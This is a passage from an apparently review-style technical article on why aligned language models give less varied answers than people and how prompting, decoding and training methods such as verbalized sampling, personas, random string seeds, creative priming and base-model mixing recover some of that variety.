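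Another comparison measures how useful varied text is for training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style maths questions with every method, and a third model supplied the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before training. Questions from direct prompting lowered it to 30.6%, while those from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling to 36.1%. Plain lists therefore achieved about two thirds of verbalized sampling's improvement over direct prompting. Accuracy also depends on how difficult and well-formed the questions are, so this is indirect evidence about variety.

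In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 18 open-weight models using a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. This prompt produced a more diverse set of answers than prompts that asked for one or two. In an appendix, they describe verbalized sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer, as similar to or possibly worse than a plain list, although the results vary with the model and with where the instruction appears in the prompt.

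The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues tested models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, many of them small. Verbalized sampling gave its largest gains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small model may do poorly at writing five answers and estimating their probabilities at once. On the evidence so far, asking for several answers is the reliable part of the method, at least when the answers are short. The added benefit of asking for probabilities depends more on the task and the model.

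Liu and colleagues also show why long lists need a check on quality. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of the distinct answers in a set $A$ and divides by the best total that a set of the same size could reach:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{distinct}(A)} \text{quality}(a)}{\text{best possible total}}$$

On requests from real chatbot users, the best single model was a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their quality was low and coverage was only 23.8%. A model picked at random for each request gave 27.8 distinct answers, with higher average quality (3.7 compared with 3.0) but lower coverage (18.1%). Picking the best model for each request in hindsight would have raised coverage to 33.0%. A trained router, a program that predicts which model will do best, reached 26.3%. Different models are good at listing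 answers to different requests, so a list prompt may help much less with one model than with another.

### Stories that stay alike

The least encouraging evidence about sequential prompts comes from fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with amateur writers on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, where users post a premise and others reply with stories. The study used 44 premises with two human stories each. Every story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, and the two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so it was unlikely that one had copied the other. Each model wrote two stories for every premise.

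The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, three mid-sized open-weight models, and three versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of fine-tuning. The study has no base model for comparison because the base version of OLMo could not produce coherent stories of the right length.

The researchers compared stories in threes instead of scoring each one. A judge saw a reference story and two others for the same premise, and decided which of the two was closer to the reference in theme, events and outcome, ignoring writing style, setting and names. If the type of author made no difference, the judge would pick the story by the same type of author as the reference half the time.

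For most of these comparisons, GPT-5 summarised the plots and an embedding model compared the summaries. When the reference was a human story, the other human story was closer to it than a model's story only 30.8% of the time. When the reference came from one of the larger models, that model's other story was the closest between 80% and 90% of the time in nearly every case. The figure for Kimi K2.5 was lower, at 73.9%, and the version of OLMo 3 7B with only supervised fine-tuning had the lowest, at 62.6%. A human story was the closest to a model's story in only 9.2% to 16.8% of such comparisons.

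These figures are win rates, not similarity scores. The human figure is below 50%, so a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. We would expect this if models write near the middle of the human range. In the earlier example on a line, people have a standard deviation of 3 around the typical answer and the default model has a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is 18 between two people, 10 between a person and the model, and 2 between two of the model's answers. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise conclude that the strongest models converge on a generic "mean" story that resembles many human stories but lacks what distinguishes them from one another.

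The automatic comparisons agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Two annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 sets of three stories and agreed with each other on 86%. Their choices showed the same pattern as the automatic comparisons. They preferred a different model's story to a human one in 91.1% of judgements when the reference was a model's story, and preferred the model's story in 72.7% when the reference was human, though the second figure comes from only 11 sets.

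Thennal D K and Hatzel then tried a demanding version of the sequential prompt. The models in a group took turns writing stories for the same premise. Each model had all the earlier stories in its context, including those by other models, and was instructed to make the next one as different from them as possible. The human writers had probably not read each other's stories, so they lacked this help.

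Each model's two stories became less alike, but they usually remained more similar to each other than to stories by other models. The models' stories also remained much more similar to one another than to the human stories. Judges were especially likely to pick GPT-5.2's stories as the closer match, regardless of the reference story. Changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 noticeably affected only the OLMo version without preference training.

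A win rate can miss an increase in variety, though. Suppose the instruction doubled the model's standard deviation on the line from 1 to 2. The average squared distance between two of its answers would rise from 2 to 8, but the average squared distance between its answers and people's would also rise, from 10 to 13. The model's answers would still be closer to each other than to people's, so the win rates might change little. The experiment therefore shows that the stories did not become as varied as people's, but it is weaker evidence that their variety barely increased.

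The judge in this test, a small model, was also the least accurate of the three automatic methods, agreeing with the annotators 77% of the time. It was trained on GPT-5's judgements of stories written without the instruction to differ.

### Why plots respond less than jokes

The contrast between jokes and stories appears in several of these studies. Plain lists raised human ratings of diversity by 1.10 points for jokes and 0.02 for stories. The jokes had more room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because verbalized sampling still raised the stories' rating by 0.32. For questions with a short, fixed set of answers, such as countries in North America, the best model in Liu and colleagues' study produced 96.9% of the possible answers with a list prompt.

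A likely reason is that a short answer contains one main idea. A list shows which ideas the model has used, and avoiding them is enough to produce something new. A story contains many choices, and a model can make the next story look different by changing the characters, the place or the century while keeping the same arc. The instruction to differ does not specify which of these choices matters.

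The results probably also differ because the studies measured diversity differently. Embeddings of full stories reflect setting and vocabulary as well as plot, while Thennal D K and Hatzel deliberately excluded names and settings. The three stories about the email, the star and the DJ each begin with something ending without warning, but they use very different words. An embedding model would therefore place them far apart, even though a judge comparing plots might find them similar. So the good results for verbalized sampling on stories may be compatible with the poor results for sequential prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel did not test verbalized sampling, so nobody knows how it would score on their measure.

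### When the user wants one answer

People often want a single joke or story, which removes most of the advantage of a list. To keep some of it, an application has to show an answer chosen at random from the list. The first answer is likely to be typical because the model has no earlier answers to avoid when writing it. In the extreme case where every user's request produces the same list of five jokes, random choice makes two users see the same joke 20% of the time instead of always, but all the users together still see only five jokes.

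Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of selection in simulated conversations. A model played a person being persuaded to donate part of a small payment to charity, and at each turn the software picked one reply to continue with. The simulated donations were closer to those of real people than with direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model they had fine-tuned on real conversations. The two best designs were asking for five replies and picking one according to the stated probabilities, and letting the model decide how many replies to write and picking one with equal chances. Since the second design ignores the probabilities, a plain list of replies might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one.

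The random choice should happen outside the model, because a model that can state a distribution may be unable to draw from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small aligned model, descriptions of probability distributions and asked for one draw at a time. For five of six common types of distribution, the model correctly identified the type and its parameters in at least 90% of cases. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%.

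They measure such errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The error is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. For the coin it is about 0.67. For the five types of distribution that the model could describe, the typical error ranged from 0.37 to 0.82, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would make by chance. Larger models without special training did no better. The best change to the prompt or the decoding removed only 19% of the error, while retraining lowered the coin's probability of heads to 4.1%.

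These tasks had a known, finite set of outcomes, and the prompt supplied the target. Verbalized sampling is harder because the model has to produce both the answers and the probabilities. But the finding supports the basic idea of having the model write out a distribution and letting software draw from it. It also suggests that adding "now choose one of these at random" to the prompt would be a poor substitute, since the model could favour the same answer each time.

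When the draw happens outside the model, the model must write five stories for the user to read one. This takes roughly five times as much text and makes the user wait longer, though it hardly matters for a one-line joke. Showing all five answers avoids the waste but leaves the user to read and compare them. NoveltyBench's combined score for quality and diversity gives less credit to later answers to account for users losing patience.

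## Putting variation into the prompt

A prompt that asks for a list makes the answers differ by keeping the earlier ones in the model's context. When the answers come from separate requests, each request can instead use a different persona, language, random string or unrelated fact.

### Spread within and between prompts

Suppose each call uses a prompt $c$ drawn at random from a set, and let $x$ be the answer's position on the line from the earlier example, where 0 is the most typical answer. The law of total variance splits the spread of the pool into two parts:

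$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c]\big)$$

The first term is the spread of the answers to a single prompt, averaged over the prompts. The second is the spread of the prompts' average answers. If every call uses the same prompt, there is only one average, so the second term is 0. Adding "be original" to that prompt may change the first term but leaves the second at 0.

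Suppose half the calls use a prompt that centres the answers on +4 and half use one that centres them on −4, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. The total variance rises from 1 to 17, as it did with the writers who moved their drafts in opposite directions. The first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 16. If the prompts centred the answers on +0.5 and −0.5 instead, the total would be only 1.25. Prompts that look very different to a reader may add little variance if they lead to nearly the same answers.

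The same rule holds for embeddings. If all answer vectors have length 1, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c$ is the average vector for prompt $c$, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ is the average for the whole pool, then

$$1 - |\bar{\mathbf{z}}|^2 = \mathbb{E}_c\big[1 - |\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c|^2\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_c\big[|\bar{\mathbf{z}}_c|^2\big] - |\bar{\mathbf{z}}|^2\Big)$$

In a large pool, the left side is the mean pairwise distance $D$.

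### How much a random input can add

Variance does not count ideas. The pool with a variance of 17 has only two clusters, because it used only two prompts. Entropy gives a limit on how many ideas a random input can add. Measured in bits, the entropy $H$ is 0 for a certain outcome and 3 for eight equally likely ones. Let $R$ be the random part of the prompt and $Y$ the idea in the answer. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid R) + I(Y;R), \qquad I(Y;R) \le H(R)$$

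Here $H(Y \mid R)$ is the variety that remains when $R$ is fixed, and $I(Y;R)$, the mutual information, measures how much $R$ reveals about the idea. An app that picks one of eight personas at random can add at most 3 bits, which would multiply the effective number of ideas, $2^H$, by eight.

The contribution can also be far smaller than the limit. A thousand equally likely life stories supply about 10 bits, but if the model compares time to a river for all of them, they add nothing to the variety of ideas. A program can produce a long random string instantly, but getting randomness in the prompt to change the model's idea is harder.

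### Personas built from real people

Dong and Yakura ran the most demanding test of personas, in which they tried to replace their 644 human writers with simulated ones. They wrote a persona for each writer from that person's answers to a background questionnaire. One persona was a 31-year-old white man with a graduate degree and a household income of $30,000 to $39,999, who placed himself at 4 on a 10-point ladder of social standing and used AI tools weekly. The prompt also included his native language and political orientation, followed by a request for a novel and surprising metaphor and a warning against clichés.

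Three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, completed the same four tasks as the people. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one by people who had worked from AI-generated ideas. The most diverse simulated pool, from Claude, had 75.3% of the diversity of the pool by people who wrote without AI.

In a second version, when a persona was based on a non-native speaker who had used their own language with the AI, the model also wrote in that language and then translated the result into English. This matched the mix of languages in the human pool. The table shows similarity to the centroid, where lower values mean more diversity. The last column compares 1 minus that similarity with the same measure for people without AI. Most of its entries are calculated from the reported averages and differences.

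| Pool | Similarity to centroid | Share of human diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | about 0.41 | 100% |
| People given AI ideas | about 0.46 | 92% |
| Claude, native languages | 0.53 | 80% |
| Claude, English only | about 0.56 | 75% |
| Qwen, English only | about 0.57 | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, native languages | 0.61 | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini, English only | 0.70 | 51% |

Using native languages instead of English reduced similarity most where the English answers were most alike. Among the personas of non-native speakers, similarity fell by 0.20 with GPT-4o mini, by 0.06 with Qwen and by 0.05 with Claude. The most diverse of these pools was still less diverse than the least diverse human pool.

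The exact share depends on the measure. By mean pairwise distance, the English-only Claude pool would reach roughly 83% of human diversity instead of 75%, because $D$ in a large pool is about 1 minus the square of the centroid similarity. Neither figure isolates the effect of the personas, because the experiment did not include a simulation without them. Claude might have reached nearly the same diversity from the instruction and ordinary sampling alone.

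Dong and Yakura also raised the temperature to 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. As the temperature rose, similarity within the pools fell, then levelled off near 0.50, still 0.04 above that of the least diverse human pool. It fell further only for GPT-4o mini at 2.0, the setting that produced the gibberish described earlier, and more than a quarter of those answers also broke the required format. The human metaphors were both more varied and more fluent, with fluency measured by how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could predict the text.

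The researchers added the simulations to the preregistered study, which has not yet been peer reviewed. The simulations cover only one kind of short answer, but the researchers chose models, languages and temperatures that favoured the simulated writers, so a weak setup probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

### Why a persona may leave the idea alone

One task in that experiment was to describe the most boring class the writer had ever sat through. A person can remember a particular teacher, a room and a broken radiator. The persona gives the model an income bracket and a position on a social ladder, but the model still has to invent the class. A set of 644 backgrounds can carry up to 9.3 bits of information, but little of it is relevant to choosing a metaphor.

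A model can follow such a persona without changing the idea. It might have a farmer write "time's a river, and it don't wait for the harvest" and a banker write "time is a river that no hedge can dam". The vocabulary differs, but both compare time to a river.

The account of preference training suggests another reason. Suppose that before preference training the farmer gives the river a probability of 0.5 and the harvest 0.4, while the banker gives the river 0.5 and a loan 0.4, and each gives the remaining 0.1 to some other idea. If we take one output from each persona, both will be about the river 25% of the time. With a $\gamma$ of 3, the river's probability rises to about 0.66 for each persona, and both outputs are about the river 43% of the time. If the farmer had instead given the harvest 0.5, the banker had given the loan 0.5, and both had given the river 0.4, the same sharpening would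 have reduced that overlap from 16% to 11%. Sharpening can therefore erase a persona's influence unless the persona changes which idea is most likely.

Murthy and colleagues' personas also relied on demographic details and likewise failed to bring any model near human diversity. More specific details might work better. Unlike an age, a job repairing church organs gives the model material for a metaphor.

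### Several languages

The language of a prompt can affect an answer's content as well as its style, because a model's Chinese training text covers different people and customs from its English text. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. They wrote versions of a question in English, Chinese and Japanese, each with a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and had the model answer each version separately. A second model translated the answers into English, and the researchers combined them.

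An enhanced version added a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. A multicultural version kept the cues but left the question in English. In preliminary tests, changing the language without including any cues did not increase diversity.

One task was to choose among four responses to a disputed social norm, such as whether people should feel obliged to attend family reunions. Two responses agreed with the norm and two disagreed, each for a different reason. The other task was to name ten people in a profession. The table shows the normalised entropy of GPT-4o's answers, which is 0 when they all fall into one category and has a maximum of 1. The figure for names is the average of the scores for nationality, ethnicity and region.

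| Prompting method | Reasons for opinions | Backgrounds of people named |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded three times | 0.079 | 0.315 |
| "Please try to be as diverse as possible" | not tested | 0.370 |
| Random personas | 0.166 | 0.335 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.344 |
| Three languages | 0.249 | 0.415 |
| Three languages, enhanced cues | 0.300 | 0.387 |
| Enhanced cues, English only | 0.280 | 0.378 |

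The random personas had professions and personalities but no cultural background. They doubled the low score for opinions but helped less with names than the plain request for diversity did. That request had an advantage with names because each reply contained ten of them, so the model could vary them within the list. The request did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose score went from 0.325 to 0.322.

Once the prompt contained a name, birthplace and food, translating it added little to the diversity of GPT-4o's answers but made them more accurate. Human annotators checked samples of 105 Chinese names. With the basic prompt, they found a real person in the right profession for 92 names when the prompt was in Chinese and 77 when it was in English. With the enhanced cues, the counts were 97 and 85. Some of the variety from the English prompts came from naming people who did not exist or did not do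 that job.

Varying the language did well in these results partly because of the tasks. If a prompt addresses the model as a Chinese speaker and the score counts nationalities, a few Chinese singers in the answers will raise the score. A metaphor for time has no such direct link to a language. Dong and Yakura's simulations are better evidence for creative work, and in them diversity increased but was not fully restored.

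Wang and colleagues found that using five languages instead of three increased diversity further. With GPT-4o, widely used languages such as Spanish and French increased it more than Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian did, while with GPT-4o mini the second group increased it more.

### Random strings as seeds

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) adds an instruction to generate a random string and manipulate it to produce one diverse response. The string has no meaning that could lead the model toward a cliché. The prompt is the same in every call, but the model writes a different string each time, so the variation enters at the start of its output.

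Suppose the model lists a thief, a glacier, a candle and a loan, numbers them from 0 to 3, and writes the string "k7Q". Computers store these characters as the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the model writes about the loan. The model might usually choose the thief, but that tendency doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Suppose the model picks each character independently and uses the remainder to choose among $M$ options, where $M$ is a prime number. Let $d_i$ be the total variation distance between the remainder from character $i$ alone and an even spread. The error of the final choice is then at most

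$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

With five options, ten characters and a $d_i$ of 0.25 for each, this is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Adding up many loaded dice and keeping only the remainder gives a nearly fair result. A model's characters depend on one another, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for that case by replacing the sum with a more elaborate calculation.

On tasks with a fixed set of options, such as flipping a coin, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a standard random number generator. Supplying a fresh random string from outside also helped, but when the options had unequal target probabilities, it helped less than a string the model generated itself. The researchers did not test outside strings on open-ended requests.

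For those requests they used NoveltyBench, with eight replies per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. The baseline prompt already contained a request for a diverse answer.

| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Combined quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a diverse answer | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| The same at temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

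The string produced the highest number of distinct answers, although the higher temperature did slightly better on the combined score. On a larger set of requests from real users, the string raised that number from 3.39 to 5.25.

The model's reasoning showed that for most requests it listed candidates and used the string to pick one. This is similar to a list prompt followed by a random choice, so if every call produces the same list, the answers can't vary beyond it. For creative requests, the model more often made a template, such as a story with a character, a place and a problem, and filled each slot using a different part of the string. Three slots with five options each allow 125 combinations, though many of these stories may share a plot.

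The method requires a model that can follow it, and Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail. In one failure, the larger QwQ-32B used only part of its string, and the result was biased because its strings tended to start with the same digit.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a training method, gives a less favourable example. Given the prompt "Name a shade of blue" 100 times, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades without a random string and 16 with one, according to the reported percentages. This is a single prompt and a fairly small model, but it shows that a random string doesn't always help. The string has no effect if the model writes it and then ignores it when choosing a shade.

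### Forbidden words and hints

Researchers had earlier borrowed techniques from crowdsourcing, where paid workers also tend to repeat obvious answers. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) tested three of these techniques on models that paraphrased sentences to create training data for classifiers. One banned certain "taboo" words, another showed the model unusual earlier paraphrases as hints, and the third gave it unusual earlier paraphrases as new sentences to paraphrase.

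Taboo words increased vocabulary variety, but not by a statistically significant amount. Hints had no consistent effect on vocabulary, but classifiers trained on the resulting data performed better and more reliably. The third technique improved neither vocabulary variety nor classifier performance. Because paraphrases have to keep the original meaning, we can't tell from this study whether forbidding words would make a model's ideas more varied.

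The coffee jokes show how banning a common answer could reduce diversity. After preference training, two users hear the same joke 49% of the time. If every prompt forbids joke A and the other probabilities keep their proportions, joke B rises from 0.27 to 0.75. Two users then hear the same joke 61% of the time, even though the jokes are less typical. In this example, a ban increases diversity only if it varies between calls. If a randomly chosen half of the prompts forbid joke A, the chance of a match falls to 39%.

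### Unrelated facts

Adding a fact for the model to work with also changes the starting point. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses* (International Conference on Computational Creativity, 2026), Wong, Goes and colleagues gave four open-weight models the Alternative Uses Task with six household objects. Under each condition, each model produced 20 uses per object, one at a time.

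The facts came in four types. One type was about the object itself. For the other three, a program picked words from WordNet, a large database of English words, choosing those closest in meaning to the object, those furthest from it, or words at random. GPT-5 then wrote up to 50 words about each chosen word.

When the prompt included a fact about the virginal, an early keyboard instrument, one model suggested using a fork to pluck its strings. A fact about Friesian horses led to the suggestion of using a fork to tease tangles out of the hair on a horse's legs. The table compares these conditions with a prompt with no added fact. The models rated novelty and value from 1 to 100, and the last column gives the estimated number of categories in a set of 20 uses.

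| Added fact | Novelty | Value | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 71.9 | 9.4 |
| About the object | 80.8 | 82.3 | no significant change |
| About a similar thing | 81.6 | 81.5 | no significant change |
| About the least similar things | 81.1 | inconclusive | 12.4 |
| About random things | 85.4 | not compared here | no significant change |

Random facts raised the novelty rating most, but only facts about the least similar things significantly increased the number of categories. Again, higher individual ratings did not guarantee a more diverse pool. Verbalized sampling raised the novelty rating only to 71.6.

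The ratings are weak evidence about human taste, because the four models that generated the uses also judged them. The categories came from grouping uses by their words, so "comb a horse" and "comb a doll" might count as two categories even though both use a fork as a comb. Other measures of word overlap gave conflicting results. Every prompt also listed the model's earlier answers, so the added facts were not the only part of the prompt that could keep the 20 uses different.

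### A second model that writes the starting point

A fact about horses may be useless when the request is to name a bakery. In creative priming, a second model reads each request and writes short guidance for it, called a primer. In one example from *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), the request was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices. The primer suggested an object that should not exist in that era, and the answering model then described an obsidian tablet with strands of metal that nobody in that society could have made.

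The researchers generated 64 answers to each NoveltyBench prompt, using a new primer for each answer. They first used Qwen3-8B without further training to write the primers and answer the prompts, then trained only the copy that wrote the primers.

| Method | Mean pairwise distance (× 100) | Distinct answers out of 64 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No primer | 12.3 | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| Untrained primer model | 20.6 | 20.0 | 91.7 |
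| Trained primer model | 33.4 | 45.3 | 85.7 |

The untrained primers increased embedding distance by two thirds, but they increased the number of distinct answers by only a tenth, which is within the margin of error. They may have changed the setting or wording of the answers more than the ideas. The primers also came from a model whose outputs had narrowed in the same way as those of the answering model, so many of the primers may have led to similar ideas.

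Training addressed this through the reward. For each request, the primer model wrote eight primers, and the answering model gave eight answers to each. The reward for a primer was a product:

$$\text{reward} = C \cdot D_{\text{within}} \cdot D_{\text{between}} \cdot P$$

$C$ combines the quality of the answers with their distance from the model's default answers. $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance among answers to the same primer, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is their average distance from answers to the other primers. $P$ is higher for primers that suit the request and differ from one another. Because the factors are multiplied, a primer scores poorly if any one of them is close to zero. $D_{\text{between}}$ grows when the primers' averages move apart, and the variance of those averages is the second term in the law of total variance.

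The trained primers also worked with models that were not used in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2.8 distinct answers in 64 attempts without primers and 28.5 with them, while its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the number of distinct answers rose by a factor of 4.5 to 10.

The comparison lacks a control that repeats a single good primer in all 64 calls. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from varying the primers and how much would come from using any one good primer. Another model judged quality, and the method requires the extra step of writing a primer before every answer. Albalak and colleagues found that primed answers stayed closer to the default model's style than answers from models trained directly for diversity did, which suggests that the gains were not mainly a change of tone.

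### Who supplies the variation

A person who writes a detailed request supplies variation without trying to. If someone asks for a wedding toast and mentions the couple's failed attempt to keep bees, the toast will differ from others because few requests contain that story. But writing a detailed request takes effort, and people who type "write me a wedding toast" provide nothing to distinguish their request from thousands of others.

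A program can supply the variation instead. Picking one word at random from a list of 100,000 adds up to 16.6 bits, far more than a choice among eight personas. But the program has to draw again for each user. Wong and colleagues used the same 20 facts about each topic for all four models. This made the comparison fair, but in an app, every user's first answer would start from the same fact.

Relying on an aligned model to supply the variation can reduce diversity again. If asked for "a random persona", it may repeatedly give the same one. Random strings avoid some of this repetition because models have weaker biases about meaningless characters than about people. Creative priming needed training to produce its largest gains.

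Variation that changes the idea can also move the answer away from what the user wanted. Plucking the strings of a virginal, a small kind of harpsichord, is an unusual use for a fork, but few people own a virginal. This may be acceptable in a brainstorming session, because the user can discard the bad ideas. Someone who needs only one toast is likely to prefer a more conventional one.

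## What changes to decoding and training recover

A prompt can make rare answers more likely only if the model can still produce them. Fine-tuning might have erased the base model's rarer answers, or it might have left them in the model but made them hard to elicit.

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any text. Text is therefore never literally erased, only made less likely. Someone who asks ten times will almost certainly not see a joke with a probability of one in a million, but changing how software picks the tokens might still bring it back. If variety returns while the weights stay the same, it must already have been in the model. Variety that returns after retraining is weaker evidence that the model already had it, since retraining can also teach a model something new.

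### Why a higher temperature recovers little

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models to find out why random sampling misses so many acceptable answers. They call a token valid if it can still lead to an acceptable answer. Raising the temperature works well only if the valid tokens all rank above the invalid ones and have fairly even probabilities. The models often fell short of both conditions.

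To test the ranking, the researchers stopped a model partway through an answer, made it continue with a chosen token, and had another model judge the finished text. One story began with "In". The most likely continuation was the year 2045, which led to a story about the last library. The token in 507th place completed the word "Inebriated", and the resulting sentence about an old streetlamp got the top score of 10. The token in 508th place was a Chinese word, and that story scored 5. Even beyond 40,000th place, there were good continuations among the bad ones.

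Common filters keep only the tokens the model ranks as most probable. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. When good and bad tokens alternate down the ranking, a strict filter discards good ones and a loose filter lets bad ones in. The losses of good tokens multiply over an answer. A filter that keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 50 steps keeps about 0.5% of the acceptable answers.

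The researchers then built a filter that let through only tokens the judge had accepted, and applied it to just two tokens of each text. The mean pairwise distance between texts reached 0.40, compared with 0.25 for temperature alone and 0.33 for top-k sampling, each at the most diverse setting that kept at least 80% of the texts valid. The weights and the prompt were the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that the model could still produce the missing variety.

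The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores varied by more than 0.1 in either direction and the judge agreed with human labels on only 81 of 100 texts. The filter is also impractical because it requires generating and judging a complete text for every candidate token.

Even a perfect ranking would not be enough if the probabilities fall too steeply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure diversity as

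$$\text{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over them. The measure is 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. Near the top of the ranking, probability tends to fall by a roughly constant factor from one token to the next. Suppose ten tokens are valid at every step, they hold the top ten places, and each token is 0.631 times as likely as the one above it. The chance of drawing a valid token is then $1 - 0.631^{10}$, or 99%. At temperature 2 the factor becomes its square root, 0.794.

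| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one token is valid | 99% | 90% |
| Effective number of valid tokens, out of 10 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Chance that a ten-token answer is valid | 90% | 35% |
| Div for ten-token answers | 0.003 | 0.15 |

Doubling the temperature makes the model use the valid answers much more evenly, but it also makes about two thirds of its answers invalid. The paper proves a general version of this for probabilities that fall by a constant factor. As the required share of valid answers approaches 100%, each step that offers a choice cuts Div by half or more.

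These quantities can be calculated exactly for two simple tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, a filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step recovered full diversity without any invalid answers. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but ordinary filters cut off the ranking in the wrong place. When the task was to list random numbers with a limit on their sum, the same filter could not recover full diversity without invalid answers, so the ranking was also at fault.

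Larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a recent commercial model, showed a similar problem. When the researchers asked it for a random city in the world, the vast majority of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile. The study does not establish whether pretraining or fine-tuning causes the uneven probabilities. Its findings explain why Dong and Yakura's simulated writers began producing gibberish at high temperature before their writing became as varied as people's.

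### Borrowing probabilities from the base model

If the base model spreads its probabilities more evenly, software can consult it while the aligned model writes. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version of this conformative decoding. At each step, nucleus sampling first removes the aligned model's least likely tokens. The software then averages the two models' log-probabilities for the tokens that remain:

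$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{aligned}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{base}} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the aligned model gives "river" a probability of 0.90, "thief" 0.08 and "loan" 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A 95% nucleus on the aligned model keeps "river" and "thief" and drops "loan". Averaging the two models' probabilities then raises "thief" to about 0.21, but "loan" stays at zero, even though the base model gives it the same probability as "thief".

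The filter keeps the base model from making the answers go off-task, but it also limits how much diversity the method can recover. In early trials, mixing the models before filtering raised diversity more but often produced poor text.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on 53 story premises from Reddit, with 50 stories per premise from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Diversity rose significantly for four of the models, though they call the gains modest. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, became no more varied in meaning within a premise, and its wording became less varied. It had lost the least diversity in fine-tuning, so there may have been less to recover. An automatic measure of how closely the stories resembled human ones did not fall.

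Running two models at once takes more computing power and requires access to the base model, which companies often do not release. The researchers tried only weighting the two models equally and used no human judges.

### The chat format

A chatbot's software wraps each request in a template of markers that separate the turns of the chat. These markers appeared throughout the aligned model's fine-tuning, so they may steer it toward the behaviour it learned there. Leaving out the markers changes only the input.

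Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the same five aligned models story premises in two ways: as plain text to complete and as a request in the chat template. The template made the stories less diverse on nearly every measure. Aligned models were also less diverse than their base versions when both received plain text, so the template accounted for only part of the loss.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the markers, because the wording changed too. The plain version contained "The story is as follows", while the chat version contained "Write a story". Both versions also supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story, a different one each time. These openings kept the base models on task, but they added variety to every pool and may have hidden some of the narrowing.

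Still, the result means that part of the lost range comes back without any change to the weights. People who run an open-weight model can try this, but users of a commercial chatbot usually can't, because the company's software adds the template.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared finished stories from OLMo 2 7B after each stage of fine-tuning and found that direct preference optimization reduced their diversity most. Yang and colleagues had counted plausible next tokens in a model of the same family and size and found a larger drop from supervised fine-tuning. The two stages may therefore reduce different kinds of diversity.

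### Putting pretrained layers back

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and its base and aligned versions have the same number of layers. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replaced some of an aligned model's layers with the corresponding layers from its base version, a method they call selective layer restoration. It needs no training and does not slow the model down.

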